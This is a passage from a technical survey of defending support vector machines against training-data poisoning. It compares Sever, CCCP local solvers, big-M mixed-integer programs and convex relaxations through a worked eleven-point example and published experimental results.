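Both algorithms need a separate, unlabelled sample of clean feature vectors as a reference for the clean distribution. Poisoning the training set does not affect this sample. But a spam filter's operator would have to collect messages that no attacker had planted. An attacker who can get messages into the training set may also be able to get them into the reference sample.

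According to *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026), a fundamental limitation of noise-tolerant learners is that they guarantee nothing if their distributional assumptions fail. A testable learner checks the data first, then either returns a classifier with a certified error rate or rejects the data for violating the assumption. A defender would therefore know when the learner cannot guarantee its error rate, though an attacker might poison the data simply to stop the system from retraining.

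### Removing points with outlying gradients

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that wraps around an ordinary training algorithm and requires less specific assumptions. It trains the model on all the data and computes the gradient of the loss at each point. For the hinge loss, this gradient is −yx if the point violates the margin and zero if it lies beyond the margin. The method then subtracts the mean gradient from each gradient and finds the direction in which these centred gradients vary most. Each point's outlier score is the squared component of its centred gradient in that direction. The method removes the points with the highest scores, retrains, and repeats until the variation is small enough. The reasoning is that poisoned points can move the model far only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction.

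In the eleven-point example, ordinary training gives w = −0.05, where each clean point has a hinge loss of 1.05 and the poisoned point has a loss of zero. A filter that removes the points with the highest loss would therefore delete clean points. If Sever centres all gradients together, it gives the poisoned point a score 100 times that of any clean point, removes it, and retrains to w = 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues centred each class separately in their classification experiments, which would stop Sever from detecting the poisoned point here, because it is the only negative example.

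Suppose a share p of the data is bad and the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, at every w. Sever then returns, with probability at least 9/10, a point where the slope of the true objective is at most of order σ√p, plus the base solver's inaccuracy. This bound does not depend on the number of features. If the loss is convex, a small slope implies a nearly optimal objective. For the hinge loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can bring the expected loss to within order p^¼ of its minimum, up to logarithmic factors, provided that not too many clean points lie near any one hyperplane. With p = 1% this is about 0.32 before constants, compared with a loss of 1 for a classifier whose weights are all zero. The ramp loss is non-convex, so a point with a small slope may be a bad local minimum.

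Poisoning cannot break the condition on the clean gradients, but Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary strongly in a few directions, which weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the average loss, so it does not rule out a backdoor.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on SVMs with an existing poisoning attack, trying many attack settings and reporting the worst results. On synthetic data with 500 features, the SVM's test error was 5.8% without poisoning. With 1.5% outliers, the worst attack against a filter that removes the highest-loss points raised the filter's error above 30%, while Sever's error under the same attack stayed close to 5.8%. With up to 3% outliers, no attack they tried raised Sever's error above 9.05%.

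The Sever experiments also used 4,137 training emails from the Enron corpus, with 5,116 features. Without poisoning, the error was 3%. At 1% outliers, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, while the other defences' worst errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. At 3% outliers, Sever's error was at most 7% on 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.53% on one of the other six. In those six cases, some poisoned points were correctly classified after the first training run, so they had zero gradient. After Sever removed other poisoned points, the retrained model misclassified these and their outlier scores rose. A third round of removal reduced the error on all six attacks to at most 7.4%.

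These results are evidence against relying on a point's loss to find poisoning, as a local solver for a capped or trimmed SVM does when it chooses which points to ignore. They do not test the ramp loss itself, because the highest-loss filter made only two rounds of removals and never sought a global minimum. Sever also had advantages that a defender would lack, since the experiments set the number of removals from the true share of outliers and tuned the regularisation on clean data. The experiments did not use the randomised removal rule and stopping condition that the theorem requires.

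### Relaxing the capped problem

Yu, Aslan and Schuurmans, in *A Polynomial-time Form of Robust Regression*, do not assume that the features are bounded, and accept a weaker guarantee instead. Each observation gets a weight η between 0 and 1, like the switch in the ramp loss, and the objective adds a penalty for lowering it. Optimising the model with the weights fixed is a convex problem, as is optimising the weights with the model fixed, but optimising both together is not.

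They rewrite the objective so that the difficulty lies in one matrix, ηηᵀ/Σηᵢ, where η is now the list of all the weights. Its rows are all multiples of the same row, so it has rank one. Dropping the rank requirement, but keeping several convex conditions that the matrix also satisfies, gives a convex problem whose minimum cannot exceed that of the original. The algorithm solves this relaxed problem, refits the model with the resulting weights, and then alternates between improving the model and improving the weights. Under mild conditions on the loss, all this takes polynomial time.

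The fitted model is guaranteed to stay within a bounded region however an attacker changes one observation, even by making its features arbitrarily large. Yu and colleagues call this achievement modest. The guarantee does not cover two bad observations, whereas exact minimisation of a bounded loss can have a breakdown point close to one half. A model that stays within the bounded region can also be inaccurate, as the discussion of breakdown points showed.

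The relaxation in *Relaxed Clipping*, the earlier work of Yu and colleagues, applies directly to an SVM whose hinge loss is capped at 1. They prove that, at the weights the method chooses, a relaxed version of the objective is at most twice the true minimum. This factor of two does not carry over to the classifier the method returns. For that classifier, they prove only that the objective stays below some finite constant, which may be too large to be useful.

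Both methods produce a certificate after training. The relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the true one, so subtracting it from the objective value of the returned classifier gives an upper limit on the optimality gap d. A defender can use this limit in the earlier bound, by which poisoning raises the clean-data objective by at most Ck(1 − s) + d. With C = 1, a cap of 1, 30 poisoned points and a certified gap of 20, the clean-data objective is at most 50 above its optimum, wherever the attacker put the points. Neither work proves a useful limit on the certified gap in advance, so an attacker may be able to choose points that make the relaxation loose. The certified gap would then be large even if the classifier were good.

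## Computing studies of local solvers

According to *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine*, solvers for ramp-loss SVMs normally use the concave-convex procedure (CCCP), which replaces the non-convex problem with a series of convex ones. CCCP is simpler than relaxations or robust filters and can be faster than ordinary SVM training, but it gives no bound on the optimality gap d, and its answer depends on where it starts.

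### The procedure step by step

Collobert and colleagues begin with the ramp loss written as one hinge minus another, max(0, 1 − m) − max(0, s − m). CCCP keeps the first hinge and replaces the subtracted one by its tangent at the current classifier. For a point with a score above s the tangent is zero, and for a point below s it is the straight line s − m. This leads to a short routine:

1. Train an ordinary hinge-loss SVM.
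2. Mark every training point whose margin score is below s.
3. Minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + C Σ mᵢ, where the second sum covers only the marked points.
4. Mark the points again with the new classifier. Stop if the marks have not changed, and otherwise go back to step 3.

The extra term in step 3 cancels the pull of the marked points. While such a point's score m is 1 or less, its two contributions, 1 − m and m, add up to 1 whatever w is. Above 1, only m remains, which penalises raising the score further. In the dual problem, the coefficient of a marked point must lie between −C and 0 instead of between 0 and C, so existing SVM software needs little change.

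The ramp objective J cannot rise from one round to the next. Let S be the objective of step 3, including the constant −Cs for each marked point, built from the current classifier w. The tangent of a concave function never lies below the function, so S is at least as large as J everywhere, and the two are equal at w. If w′ is the minimiser of S, then

J(w′) ≤ S(w′) ≤ S(w) = J(w).

Collobert and colleagues also show that the procedure ends. The problem in step 3 depends only on which points are marked, and n points allow at most 2ⁿ patterns of marks. J falls strictly whenever the marks change, so no pattern can recur. This bound is too large to guarantee a short running time, but in their experiments a few rounds after the first were enough.

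### Accuracy and training time in 2006

Collobert and colleagues compared the two losses on four datasets with an RBF kernel, averaging results over ten train-test splits. They chose all settings, including s, on validation data. Waveform and Banana are artificial datasets, and Adult is a standard benchmark. The task in USPS+N is to distinguish the digit 0 from other handwritten digits, with 10% label noise.

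| Dataset | Training points | Test error, hinge | Test error, ramp | Support vectors, hinge | Support vectors, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 4,000 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 983 | 865 |
| Banana | 4,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1,029 | 891 |
| USPS+N | 7,329 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3,317 | 601 |
| Adult | 32,562 | 15.1% | 15.0% | 11,347 | 4,588 |

The error hardly changed, while the number of support vectors fell by 82% on USPS+N and by 60% on Adult. Ten per cent noise on 7,329 points means roughly 730 wrong labels, which is more than the total number of support vectors in the ramp-loss classifier, so CCCP must have excluded many of the mislabelled points. Even so, the hinge-loss SVM's error was only 0.5%. The noise was random and the kernel limited every point's influence, so there was little error for the cap to remove. These results are therefore better evidence about size and speed than about security.

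The choice of s strongly affected the number of support vectors. With s = 0, this number grew roughly with the square root of the number of training points on both USPS+N and Adult. With s = −1, the growth on Adult was close to linear, as it is for the hinge loss. Values of s between 0 and 1 reduced the number of support vectors further but increased the test error.

CCCP took less than twice as long as the SVM when it started from the full hinge solution. Its first round is the SVM, so all the later rounds together took less time than the first. The later rounds are quick because they involve fewer support vectors.

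Collobert and colleagues then also shortened the first round by training the starting SVM on a random part of the data and using its scores to mark all the points. SVM training time grows at least with the square of the number of points, so training on a tenth of the data takes at most about a hundredth of the time. Starting with a third of the data on USPS+N and a tenth on Adult was enough to match the ordinary SVM's accuracy. Training was more than twice as fast as the ordinary SVM's on USPS+N and more than four times as fast on Adult.

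CCCP was tuned for speed at similar accuracy, so some of the gain may come from the tuning, and the comparison leaves out the time spent searching for a good s. Still, the result contradicts the usual assumption that a non-convex loss must make training slower. The result applies to finding a local solution, and a defender needs to know which local solution the solver found.

### A start that keeps the poison

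In the eleven-point example, CCCP fails with its default start. Step 1 gives the hinge solution, w = −0.05. At that classifier each clean point has a score of −0.05 and the poisoned point has a score of 1. With s = 0, step 2 marks all ten clean points and leaves the poisoned one unmarked. For w below 1, the marked points contribute a constant 10 to the objective of step 3, which becomes

½w² + 10 + max(0, 1 + 20w).

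Its minimum is again at w = −0.05. The marks do not change, so the procedure stops at the bad local minimum, with the clean data discarded as outliers.

A start at w = 1 ends differently. The clean points have scores of 1 and the poisoned point has a score of −20, so step 2 marks only the poisoned point. For w above −0.05, step 3 minimises

½w² + 10 max(0, 1 − w) + 1,

and the answer is w = 1. The procedure stops there after one round.

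With a cap of 2, the default start fails for another reason. No score is below s = −1 at the hinge solution, so CCCP marks no points and returns the hinge-loss SVM unchanged.

The default start helps when poisoning has damaged the hinge solution without reversing it. The table lists the hinge solution and the final CCCP result for different positions of the poisoned point along the axis.

| Poisoned point at x | Hinge solution | After CCCP, cap 1 | After CCCP, cap 2 |
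|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10.5 | −0.095 | −0.095 | −0.095 |
| 20 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

At x = 9.5 the hinge-loss SVM has lost half its weight, and CCCP restores the lost weight. At x = 9.9 the poisoned point has a score of −0.99 under the hinge solution, just above the cut-off for a cap of 2, so it still influences the classifier. Beyond x = 10 the starting classifier is reversed, and CCCP leaves it reversed. In this example, an attacker who can reverse the hinge-loss SVM therefore also defeats the ramp loss, even without knowing that the defender uses it.

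### Better starting points

Starting CCCP from the hinge solution on a random subset of the data, which Collobert and colleagues introduced for speed, can also help defend against poisoning. In the example, a random subset of four points excludes the poisoned one with probability 7/11, or 64%. The hinge solution is then w = 1, and CCCP stays there.

With more poisoned points, a defender would have to draw several subsets. If 3% of the data are poisoned, a random subset of 50 points has about a 22% chance of being clean, and drawing 19 subsets gives a 99% chance that at least one is. For subsets of 200 points, the chance of a clean subset drops to 0.2%, and the defender needs about 2,000 subsets for the same 99% chance. Collobert and colleagues used a tenth of Adult, which is more than 3,000 points, and a subset that large would almost always contain poisoned points even if only 1% of the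 data were poisoned. A few poisoned points do not necessarily spoil the solver's starting solution, but distant ones may.

After several runs, the defender would naturally choose the classifier with the lowest ramp objective on the full training set. This works in the eleven-point example, where the values are 1.5 and about 10.001. With this choice, d is no larger than in any single run, but the defender still doesn't know how large it is.

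A small set of trusted examples, which the defender has checked by hand, gives a stronger guarantee. Let w₀ be a classifier trained only on those examples, and let CCCP start by marking the full training set with the scores of w₀. As before, F is the ramp objective on all the data, G is its value on the clean points alone, and k is the number of points the attacker added. Because CCCP never raises F, its result ŵ satisfies

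G(ŵ) ≤ F(ŵ) ≤ F(w₀) ≤ G(w₀) + Ck(1 − s).

The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted classifier instead of the optimality gap. In the earlier example with C = 1, a cap of 1 and 30 poisoned points, an exact solver guaranteed a clean-data objective of at most 90. If the trusted classifier w₀ has a clean-data objective of 80, CCCP guarantees at most 110. In the eleven-point example, a single trusted point at x = 1 is enough, since the hinge solution on that point alone is w = 1.

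A local solver with a trusted start can resist poisoning better than an exact solver. In the two-feature backdoor example, the global minimiser of the ramp objective with s = 0 contains the backdoor, and the harmless solution w = (1, 0) is only a local minimum. Trusted clean points give w₀ = (1, 0), where the poisoned point has a score of −1, so CCCP marks it and stays at the harmless solution. If the defender instead used several random starts and kept the result with the lowest objective, a run that found the backdoor would be chosen, because its objective would be 0.505, compared with 1.5 for the harmless solution. The trusted start helps here because the poisoned point's score under w₀ is below s, and it would not help against a poisoned point that scored above s.

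### When the end point is a local minimum

If CCCP stops at a classifier that gives no training point a score of exactly s, that classifier is a local minimum of the ramp objective. Small enough changes to the classifier move no score across s, so near it the ramp objective equals the step 3 objective, which the classifier minimises.

Scores exactly at s cause problems because the loss has a kink there. Wang, Shao and Xiu (2020), in *Proximal Operator and Optimality Conditions for Ramp Loss SVM*, give an example with three points, C = 0.25 and s = 0. The points (3, 3) and (6, −2) are positive and (1, 1) is negative. The classifier w = (0.5, 0.5), b = −2 gives them scores of 1, 0 and 1, with an objective of 0.5, and satisfies the conditions that Collobert and colleagues derived for a minimum. It is not a local minimum, because gradually rotating w to (0.625, 0.375) raises the score of 0 to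 1, leaves the other two unchanged, and steadily lowers the objective to 0.27. A version of CCCP that marked scores equal to s in step 2 would stop at the first classifier. CCCP as given above would move away from it, because step 2 marks only scores strictly below s, so the point with a score of 0 still affects the next classifier.

Wang and colleagues propose a stricter condition, which they name P-stationarity. It concerns each point's shortfall u = 1 − m and its coefficient α in the solution. For some positive constant γ, the value v = u must minimise

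C × min(1, max(0, v)) + (v − u − γα)²/(2γ)

over all v. An ordinary slope condition looks only at the immediate surroundings of u, whereas this one also compares u with values on the other side of the bend. The minimiser has a closed formula, so the check is cheap. Wang and colleagues prove that every P-stationary point is a local minimum. In the other direction, their theorem covers only global minimisers, and requires that the features and the constant term are linearly independent over the training set.

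The condition alone does not separate clean solutions from poisoned ones. In the eleven-point example both minima satisfy it, the poisoned solution (w = −0.05) for γ up to 0.1 and the clean one (w = 1) for γ up to 200. A solver that required γ above 0.1 would reject the poisoned solution. The limits differ because the clean points have shortfalls of 1.05 at w = −0.05, barely beyond the bend, while the poisoned point has a shortfall of 21 at w = 1.

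### Searching past a local minimum

Huang and colleagues changed the problem to make local minima easier to escape. Their ramp-loss linear programming SVM (2014) replaces ½‖w‖² with the sum of the coefficients αᵢ, which makes the whole objective piecewise linear. Each round of their version of CCCP therefore solves a linear program. At a tie they use half the slope of the tangent, and they warn that the result is not necessarily a local minimum.

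To escape a local minimum, Huang and colleagues use a method called hill detouring. They first rewrite the problem so that the objective is concave and the permitted solutions form a region with flat faces. A local minimum is then normally at a corner of this region. The method looks for another permitted solution whose objective is lower by one millionth. It leaves the region and moves along the surface where the objective has that value, from one flat piece to the next, solving a linear program at each piece to find the direction back towards the region. If it re-enters the region, ordinary descent restarts from the new point. If no permitted solution with that value exists, the current one is within a millionth of the global minimum. Huang and colleagues stopped each search after 50 steps, so a failed search does not prove that no such solution exists.

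They tested this on four small datasets, starting from a classifier with no weights that gives every point the more common label.

| Dataset | Training points | First objective | Final objective | Time to first | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spect | 80 | 36.59 | 5.40 | 0.3 s | 36 s |
| Monk1 | 124 | 9.94 | 7.11 | 4.0 s | 39 s |
| Monk2 | 169 | 9.17 | 5.48 | 12.3 s | 120 s |
| Monk3 | 122 | 4.92 | 4.02 | 3.9 s | 37 s |

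On Spect the first solution had nearly seven times the objective of the last, so its optimality gap was at least 31 on the table's scale. No attacker had poisoned these datasets, so poor local solutions also occur on ordinary data. A starting point that ignores the features avoids an attacker's influence on them, but it can still be a bad one.

Improving the first solution took about 8 to 120 times as long as finding it, on fewer than 200 points. Later escapes tended to take longer than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues also ran a genetic algorithm repeatedly for a similar amount of time, and it ended with a higher objective than hill detouring on all four datasets. They recommend hill detouring when outliers are severe and there is plenty of time, and the local method otherwise.

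### Faster local solvers

*Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* puts the running time of CCCP at order t × n^κ, where t is the number of rounds and κ lies between 1 and 2.3. To shorten each round, its method finds points whose final coefficients can already be determined and drops them from the calculation. Step 3 is a convex problem, so its duality gap bounds the distance between the current solution and the optimum of that step. If a point's gradient is large compared with this bound, its coefficient must end at one of its two limits, and the solver can fix it there. A second rule carries these decisions over to the next round.

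On four datasets with 20,000 training points each, screening cut the computing time by almost half in most settings. "Safe" means that the screening does not change the solution of step 3. Screening does not protect against poisoning, because a CCCP run that would end at a poisoned local minimum still ends there.

In online training, where points arrive one at a time, the result also depends on their order. Wang and colleagues mention a 2009 method by Wang and Vucetic that speeds up CCCP by working on a small set of points at a time. Suppose a learner ignores any new point with a score below 0. If the poisoned point in the example arrives first, the learner sets w = −0.05 and then ignores all ten clean points. If a clean point arrives first, the learner sets w = 1 and ignores the poisoned point. An attacker whose points arrive early may therefore need very few of them, and a defender can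 counter this by starting with trusted points.

The largest speed gains come from a solver that works on w directly. *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* slightly alters the ramp loss capped at 1, so that it rises with a slope of 6/5 up to a shortfall of 2/3 and then curves smoothly into the cap. Its solver, an alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), treats the shortfalls as separate variables and updates them in turn with w and b. It computes the new shortfalls from a closed formula and the new w from a system of linear equations that includes only the points currently influencing the boundary.

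On artificial data with two features and 30,000 training points, this solver took 0.031 seconds, while a ramp-loss SVM trained with CCCP took 2,886 seconds, about 93,000 times as long. This dataset favours the new method because with two features the linear system has only two unknowns, while the dual form of CCCP has one coefficient per training point. On a dataset with 9,888 points and 300 features, the solver still needed only about 20 iterations. Accuracy changed much less than speed, averaging 86.7% for the new loss, 86.2% for the ramp loss and 86.3% for the hinge loss over five standard datasets.

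The accompanying theorem, headed "global convergence", shows only that if the iterates converge, their limit is P-stationary for the new loss and therefore a local minimum. It does not establish that they converge, or which local minimum the solver finds. The solver's setting for γ affects which minima it can converge to. In the eleven-point example, the poisoned solution w = −0.05 is P-stationary for the new loss only if γ is below about 0.36, while the clean solution w = 1 remains so up to 200. With γ = 1, the solver therefore cannot converge to the poisoned solution, but it is not guaranteed to converge to the clean one either.

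The solver also always starts with every weight at 0.01 and b = 0, which no attacker can influence. In the example, such a start would lead to w = 1 under CCCP with s = 0. But this is luck, because the same start would lead to the poisoned solution if all the labels were swapped.

### How many local minima there are

Zhang and colleagues study an SVM with a related loss, which is 1 for every score below 1 and 0 otherwise. They prove that a classifier is a local minimum of this 0/1-loss SVM if and only if it has the widest possible margin on the points with scores of at least 1, ignoring the rest. A local minimum is therefore the result of choosing which points to ignore and then running ordinary convex training on the others.

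They also prove that such a minimum is a local minimum of the ramp-loss SVM if C exceeds every coefficient αᵢ in the solution and the cap is smaller than the shortfall of every ignored point. In the eleven-point example, the clean solution meets these conditions if C is above 0.1 and the cap is below 21. The poisoned solution meets them if C is above 0.0025 and the cap is below 1.05. Both solutions are therefore local minima when C = 1 and the cap is 1.

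Zhang and colleagues list five such solutions for a training set of only four points, two positive and two negative. By their theorem, all five are also local minima of the ramp objective if C is above 4 and the cap is just below 1.

Their experiments used eight datasets of 208 to 3,140 points and did not measure training time. At most settings, the local solution for the 0/1 loss had a lower 0/1 objective than the ramp-loss solutions from CCCP, as one would expect from a solver that targets that objective. On some datasets, however, CCCP or the ordinary SVM misclassified a smaller share of points over part of the range of settings. Zhang and colleagues note that a mixed-integer program could list all the local solutions, but that this is inefficient even for training sets of moderate size.

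## Computing studies of exact solutions and convex relaxations

An exact solver bounds the optimality gap d because, unlike CCCP and other local solvers, it also computes a lower bound on the minimum. Most of the work goes into raising that lower bound.

### A switch for every point

Brooks wrote ramp-loss training with a cap of 2 as a mixed-integer program, in which each training point has a continuous variable ξ and a switch z:

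minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ (ξᵢ + 2zᵢ)

subject to mᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ − Mzᵢ, with ξᵢ between 0 and 2 and zᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

When z = 0, the variable ξ must be at least as large as the point's shortfall, 1 − m, and the point's loss is the ordinary hinge loss. If the shortfall exceeds 2, ξ cannot be large enough, so z must be 1. The large constant M then turns the constraint off, and the point's loss is fixed at 2.

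M must be at least as large as the shortfall of every capped point at the best solution. With a cap of 2, the best classifier in the eleven-point example is w = 1, which has an objective of 2.5 and gives the poisoned point a shortfall of 21. Setting M to 10 would rule this classifier out. The solver would return w = 0.45, with an objective of 7.60, and certify it as optimal.

### Branch and bound

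The solver first lets every z take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is convex, and its minimum cannot exceed that of the original. The solver then picks a point whose z is fractional and creates two branches, one with z = 0 and one with z = 1. It solves the relaxed problem in each branch and keeps splitting. It discards a branch if the relaxed minimum there is no lower than the objective value of the best complete solution found so far.

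The solver tracks the best objective value found so far, V, and a lower bound L, which is the lowest bound among the remaining branches. The certified relative gap is (V − L)/V, and d is at most V − L. Since n switches have 2ⁿ settings, the method is practical only if it can discard most branches early, which requires a high lower bound.

A large M makes the bound low. In the relaxed problem, covering a shortfall h with ξ adds h to the loss, while covering it with a fractional z adds only 2h/M. So if M is above 2 and large enough to cover every shortfall, the relaxed problem is an ordinary hinge-loss SVM with C replaced by 2C/M. Cepeda, Gómez and Han (2024), in *Robust support vector machines via conic optimization*, derive a similar equivalence for the 0/1 loss. They also show that the bound falls towards zero as M grows, whatever the data, because a classifier with w = 0 needs a switch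 value of only 1/M per point. The relaxed solution is then little help in choosing which points' losses to cap.

This is awkward for a defender because the relaxed problem shares the hinge loss's weakness to distant points, and a distant point also forces M to be large.

### Tightening M

Giving each point its own M can fix much of this. The table shows this approach on the eleven-point example with a cap of 2, starting from the poisoned hinge solution w = −0.05, whose ramp objective is 10.50.

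| M values | M for clean points | M for the poisoned point | Best objective so far, V | Lower bound, L | Relaxed solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all points | 92.7 | 92.7 | 10.50 | 0.23 | w = −0.05 |
| One per point | 5.6 | 92.7 | 10.50 | 0.95 | w = 1 |
| One per point, recomputed | 3.2 | 45.7 | 2.50 | 1.42 | w = 1 |

Any classifier at least as good as the hinge solution must have ½w² ≤ 10.50, so w lies between −4.58 and 4.58. The shortfall is then at most 5.6 for a clean point and 92.7 for the poisoned point. With a single M, the relaxed solution is still the poisoned classifier. With separate values of M, misclassifying clean points is penalised more heavily, and the relaxed solution moves to w = 1. Its true objective is 2.50, which gives a new V and smaller values of M.

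In the last row, the relaxed objective is at most 2.50 only when w is between 0.76 and 1.51. Throughout that range, the poisoned point has a shortfall above 16, so its z must be 1, and the clean points have shortfalls below 0.25, so their z values must be 0. Fixing these values leaves one convex problem, whose minimum is 2.50. This proves that w = 1 is optimal without any branching, even though the solver started from the classifier at which CCCP gets stuck.

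*Tightening big Ms in Integer Programming Formulations for Support Vector Machines with Ramp Loss* (Baldomero-Naranjo, Martínez-Merino and Rodríguez-Chía, 2020) automates this kind of reasoning. The method trains a hinge-loss SVM, caps the points with a shortfall above 2, and retrains on the others to get a first value of V. The starting M for a point is √(2V) times its distance from the furthest point of the same class. The method then computes how large each weight and the offset b can be without pushing the relaxed objective above V, and uses these limits to find the largest possible shortfall. It repeats this cycle, in which every problem is convex, until the limits stop improving.

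The starting M for each point uses the furthest point in its class, so one remote poisoned point raises it for every point with the same label. An attacker can therefore weaken the first lower bound without damaging the classifier much. The later steps can undo some of this weakening because they can compute a separate limit for each point.

### Cuts from overlapping classes

Brooks also strengthened the program with cuts, which are extra constraints that every true solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. For example, if a positive point lies inside a triangle formed by three negative points, no straight line can separate it from all three, so any linear classifier must incur some loss on these four points.

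The constraints force the sum of ξ + 2z over the four points to be at least 2. If any switch z is 1, that switch alone adds 2 to the sum. If all four switches are 0, the inner point's output is at least 1 minus its ξ. That output is also a weighted average of the outputs at the corners, so it is at most −1 plus the same weighted average of the corners' ξ values. Both bounds can hold only if the four ξ values add up to at least 2.

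Without the cut, the relaxed problem could set all four switches to 1/M, for a total penalty of 8/M, which is 0.08 when M = 100. With the cut, the penalty is at least 2. Penalties from groups that share no points add up, so ten separate triangles of this kind raise the lower bound to at least 20C. With more features, the triangle becomes a simplex, which has one more corner than there are features, and the solver must find useful groups among a rapidly growing number of candidates.

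### How many points the solvers could handle

According to Cepeda and colleagues, the solver in Brooks's study finished 39% of the 1,425 problem instances. On the rest, the average gap after ten minutes of branch and bound was above 70%. Their own tests of the single-M formulation for the 0/1 loss went no better, even with Gurobi, a faster general-purpose commercial solver. Gurobi could not solve instances with 100 points and three features in ten minutes, and it solved none with 200 points, typically leaving gaps above 50%.

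Baldomero-Naranjo and colleagues gave the solver CPLEX 12.7 two hours per problem on a 3.7 GHz Xeon computer with 32 GB of memory and tested five values of C from 0.01 to 100. For their baseline, they stated the rule for each switch, "if z = 0, the margin constraint holds", directly and let CPLEX derive local values of M during the search.

The tests on the standard SVM with the squared norm used 30 simulated problems of 160 points each, drawn from data that Brooks had designed. Tightening M solved six of them, while the baseline solved none and left gaps of 58% to 86%. Tightening helped least on the ten problems with ten features, solving none and leaving gaps of 28% to 55%.

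On six real datasets with 194 to 683 points, tightening solved 12 of 30 problems and the baseline solved two. Ten of the 12 came from two breast cancer datasets, with 569 and 683 points, and each took at most 411 seconds. A third breast cancer dataset had only 194 points, but its gaps after two hours were 37% to 62%.

Overlap between the classes can explain why the smaller dataset was harder. Each capped point adds 2C to the objective, so a solution with an objective of at most V can cap no more than V/(2C) points. If a linear classifier separates the classes well, V is small and there are few combinations to check. Adding k poisoned points can raise the optimum by up to 2Ck, which allows up to k more capped points. Solutions may therefore be harder to prove optimal on poisoned data than on the same data without the poison.

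Replacing ½‖w‖² with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, makes the relaxed problems linear programs, which solvers handle faster. With this change, Baldomero-Naranjo and colleagues scaled to a dataset of 5,000 points with 22 features from a neural network competition.

| C | Tightened M: time | Tightened M: gap | Baseline: time | Baseline: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 166 s | 0% | 406 s | 0% |
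| 10 | 799 s | 0% | 2 h | 38% |
| 1 | 5.2 h | 8% | 5.2 h | 63% |
| 0.1 | 72 min | 0% | 2 h | 88% |
| 0.01 | 3.1 h | 32% | 3.1 h | 97% |

The tightening had no time limit, so some totals exceed two hours. At C = 0.1, tightening took all but 47 seconds of the 72 minutes. That run grouped similar points into clusters and computed one M per cluster. Computing one M per point took 3.3 hours in total, and computing one M per class left a gap of 47%.

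Tighter values of M do not always make the solver faster, though. On 267 heart scans with C = 100, using one M per point left an optimality gap of about 51% after two hours, while using one looser M per class led to a proven optimum in under 30 seconds. Some of the quickest solutions in the ℓ1 tests may also be of little use as filters, because when C is small enough, the best ℓ1 classifier has w = 0 and ignores the features.

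### Semidefinite relaxations

A convex relaxation can also be used as a training method by itself, without branching. Xu, Crammer and Schuurmans did this for the capped hinge loss in *Robust support vector machine training via convex outlier ablation* (2006). They gave each point a weight between 0 and 1, as in the relaxations described earlier, and replaced the products of these weights with the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix (one whose quadratic form is never negative). The resulting problem is convex, but the matrix has a row and a column for every training point, so 50 points need 2,500 entries. Brooks calls the method computationally intensive at that size.

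Relaxed clipping, the 2010 method of Yu and colleagues, avoids handling this matrix directly by rewriting the relaxation as a search over two numbers per training point, with no bad local optima. Each evaluation needs only the leading eigenvector of a matrix, the direction that the matrix stretches most. The solver finds this vector by repeated multiplication, and it never has to write out the full matrix because the matrix is a product of small factors. Each multiplication takes time proportional to the number of points times the number of features.

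If the leading eigenvector at the optimum is unique, it gives the exact solution of the capped problem. Usually several directions share the largest eigenvalue, so the method solves a small semidefinite program over those directions, averages them into one weight per point, and retrains the model with those weights.

For regression with 200 training points and five features, Yu and colleagues report average certified gaps of 1.7% without outliers, 0.1% when each training point had a 20% chance of being an outlier, and 0.7% when that chance was 40%. These gaps are far smaller than those from branch and bound with a loose M. However, they are for a capped squared error, and the relaxation may not be as tight for a capped hinge loss.

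In that experiment, the relaxation was only slightly more accurate than a local solver that alternates between updating the model and the weights. With 20% outliers, their test errors were 2.68 and 2.75, compared with 25.11 for least squares. In three small demonstrations with one feature, the relaxation found the right line every time, while the local solver ended at a wrong one twice.

Their classification test used 200 training points from a distribution that Long and Servedio constructed to make convex losses fail under random label noise. The error on clean test data was as follows.

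| Wrong labels in training | Logistic regression | Capped loss, local solver | Capped loss, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 17.7% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 10.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from capping the loss, and the relaxation adds a little more. At 20% noise, the difference between the two solvers is well within the variation across the 50 repetitions. Yu and colleagues describe the method as slower than ordinary convex training but usable on problems of moderate size, and their largest training set had 500 points.

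### Borrowing convexity from the margin term

Cepeda and colleagues start from the 0/1 loss, which adds a fixed penalty λ for every score below 1. They look for the closest loss that lies below it, so that its minimum is a valid lower bound. Because ‖w‖² curves upwards, the losses may curve downwards as long as the sum stays convex. If each loss had to be convex by itself, the best choice would be the weak hinge relaxation.

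For a point with shortfall h, their loss is

- 0 if h ≤ 0
- 2√(λγ) h − γh² if h is between 0 and √(λ/γ)
- λ if h is larger.

Each training point i has its own constant γᵢ, which sets how sharply its loss bends. The objective, ‖w‖² plus the sum of the losses, is convex if the matrix I − Σᵢ γᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix. This matrix has one row per feature instead of one per training point. Solving one semidefinite program gives both the γᵢ and the trained classifier.

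In the eleven-point example with λ = 2, which corresponds to C = 1 when the whole objective is doubled, the true minimum is 3 at w = 1. The convexity condition requires the sum of γx² over the points to be at most 1. Setting γ to 0.01 for each clean point and 0.00225 for the poisoned one meets this limit exactly, since 10 × 0.01 + 400 × 0.00225 = 1. The relaxed minimum is then about 2.83, also at w = 1, so the relaxation gives the right classifier with a certified gap of 6%. The relaxed objective has no second local minimum at w = −0.05 where a solver could get stuck.

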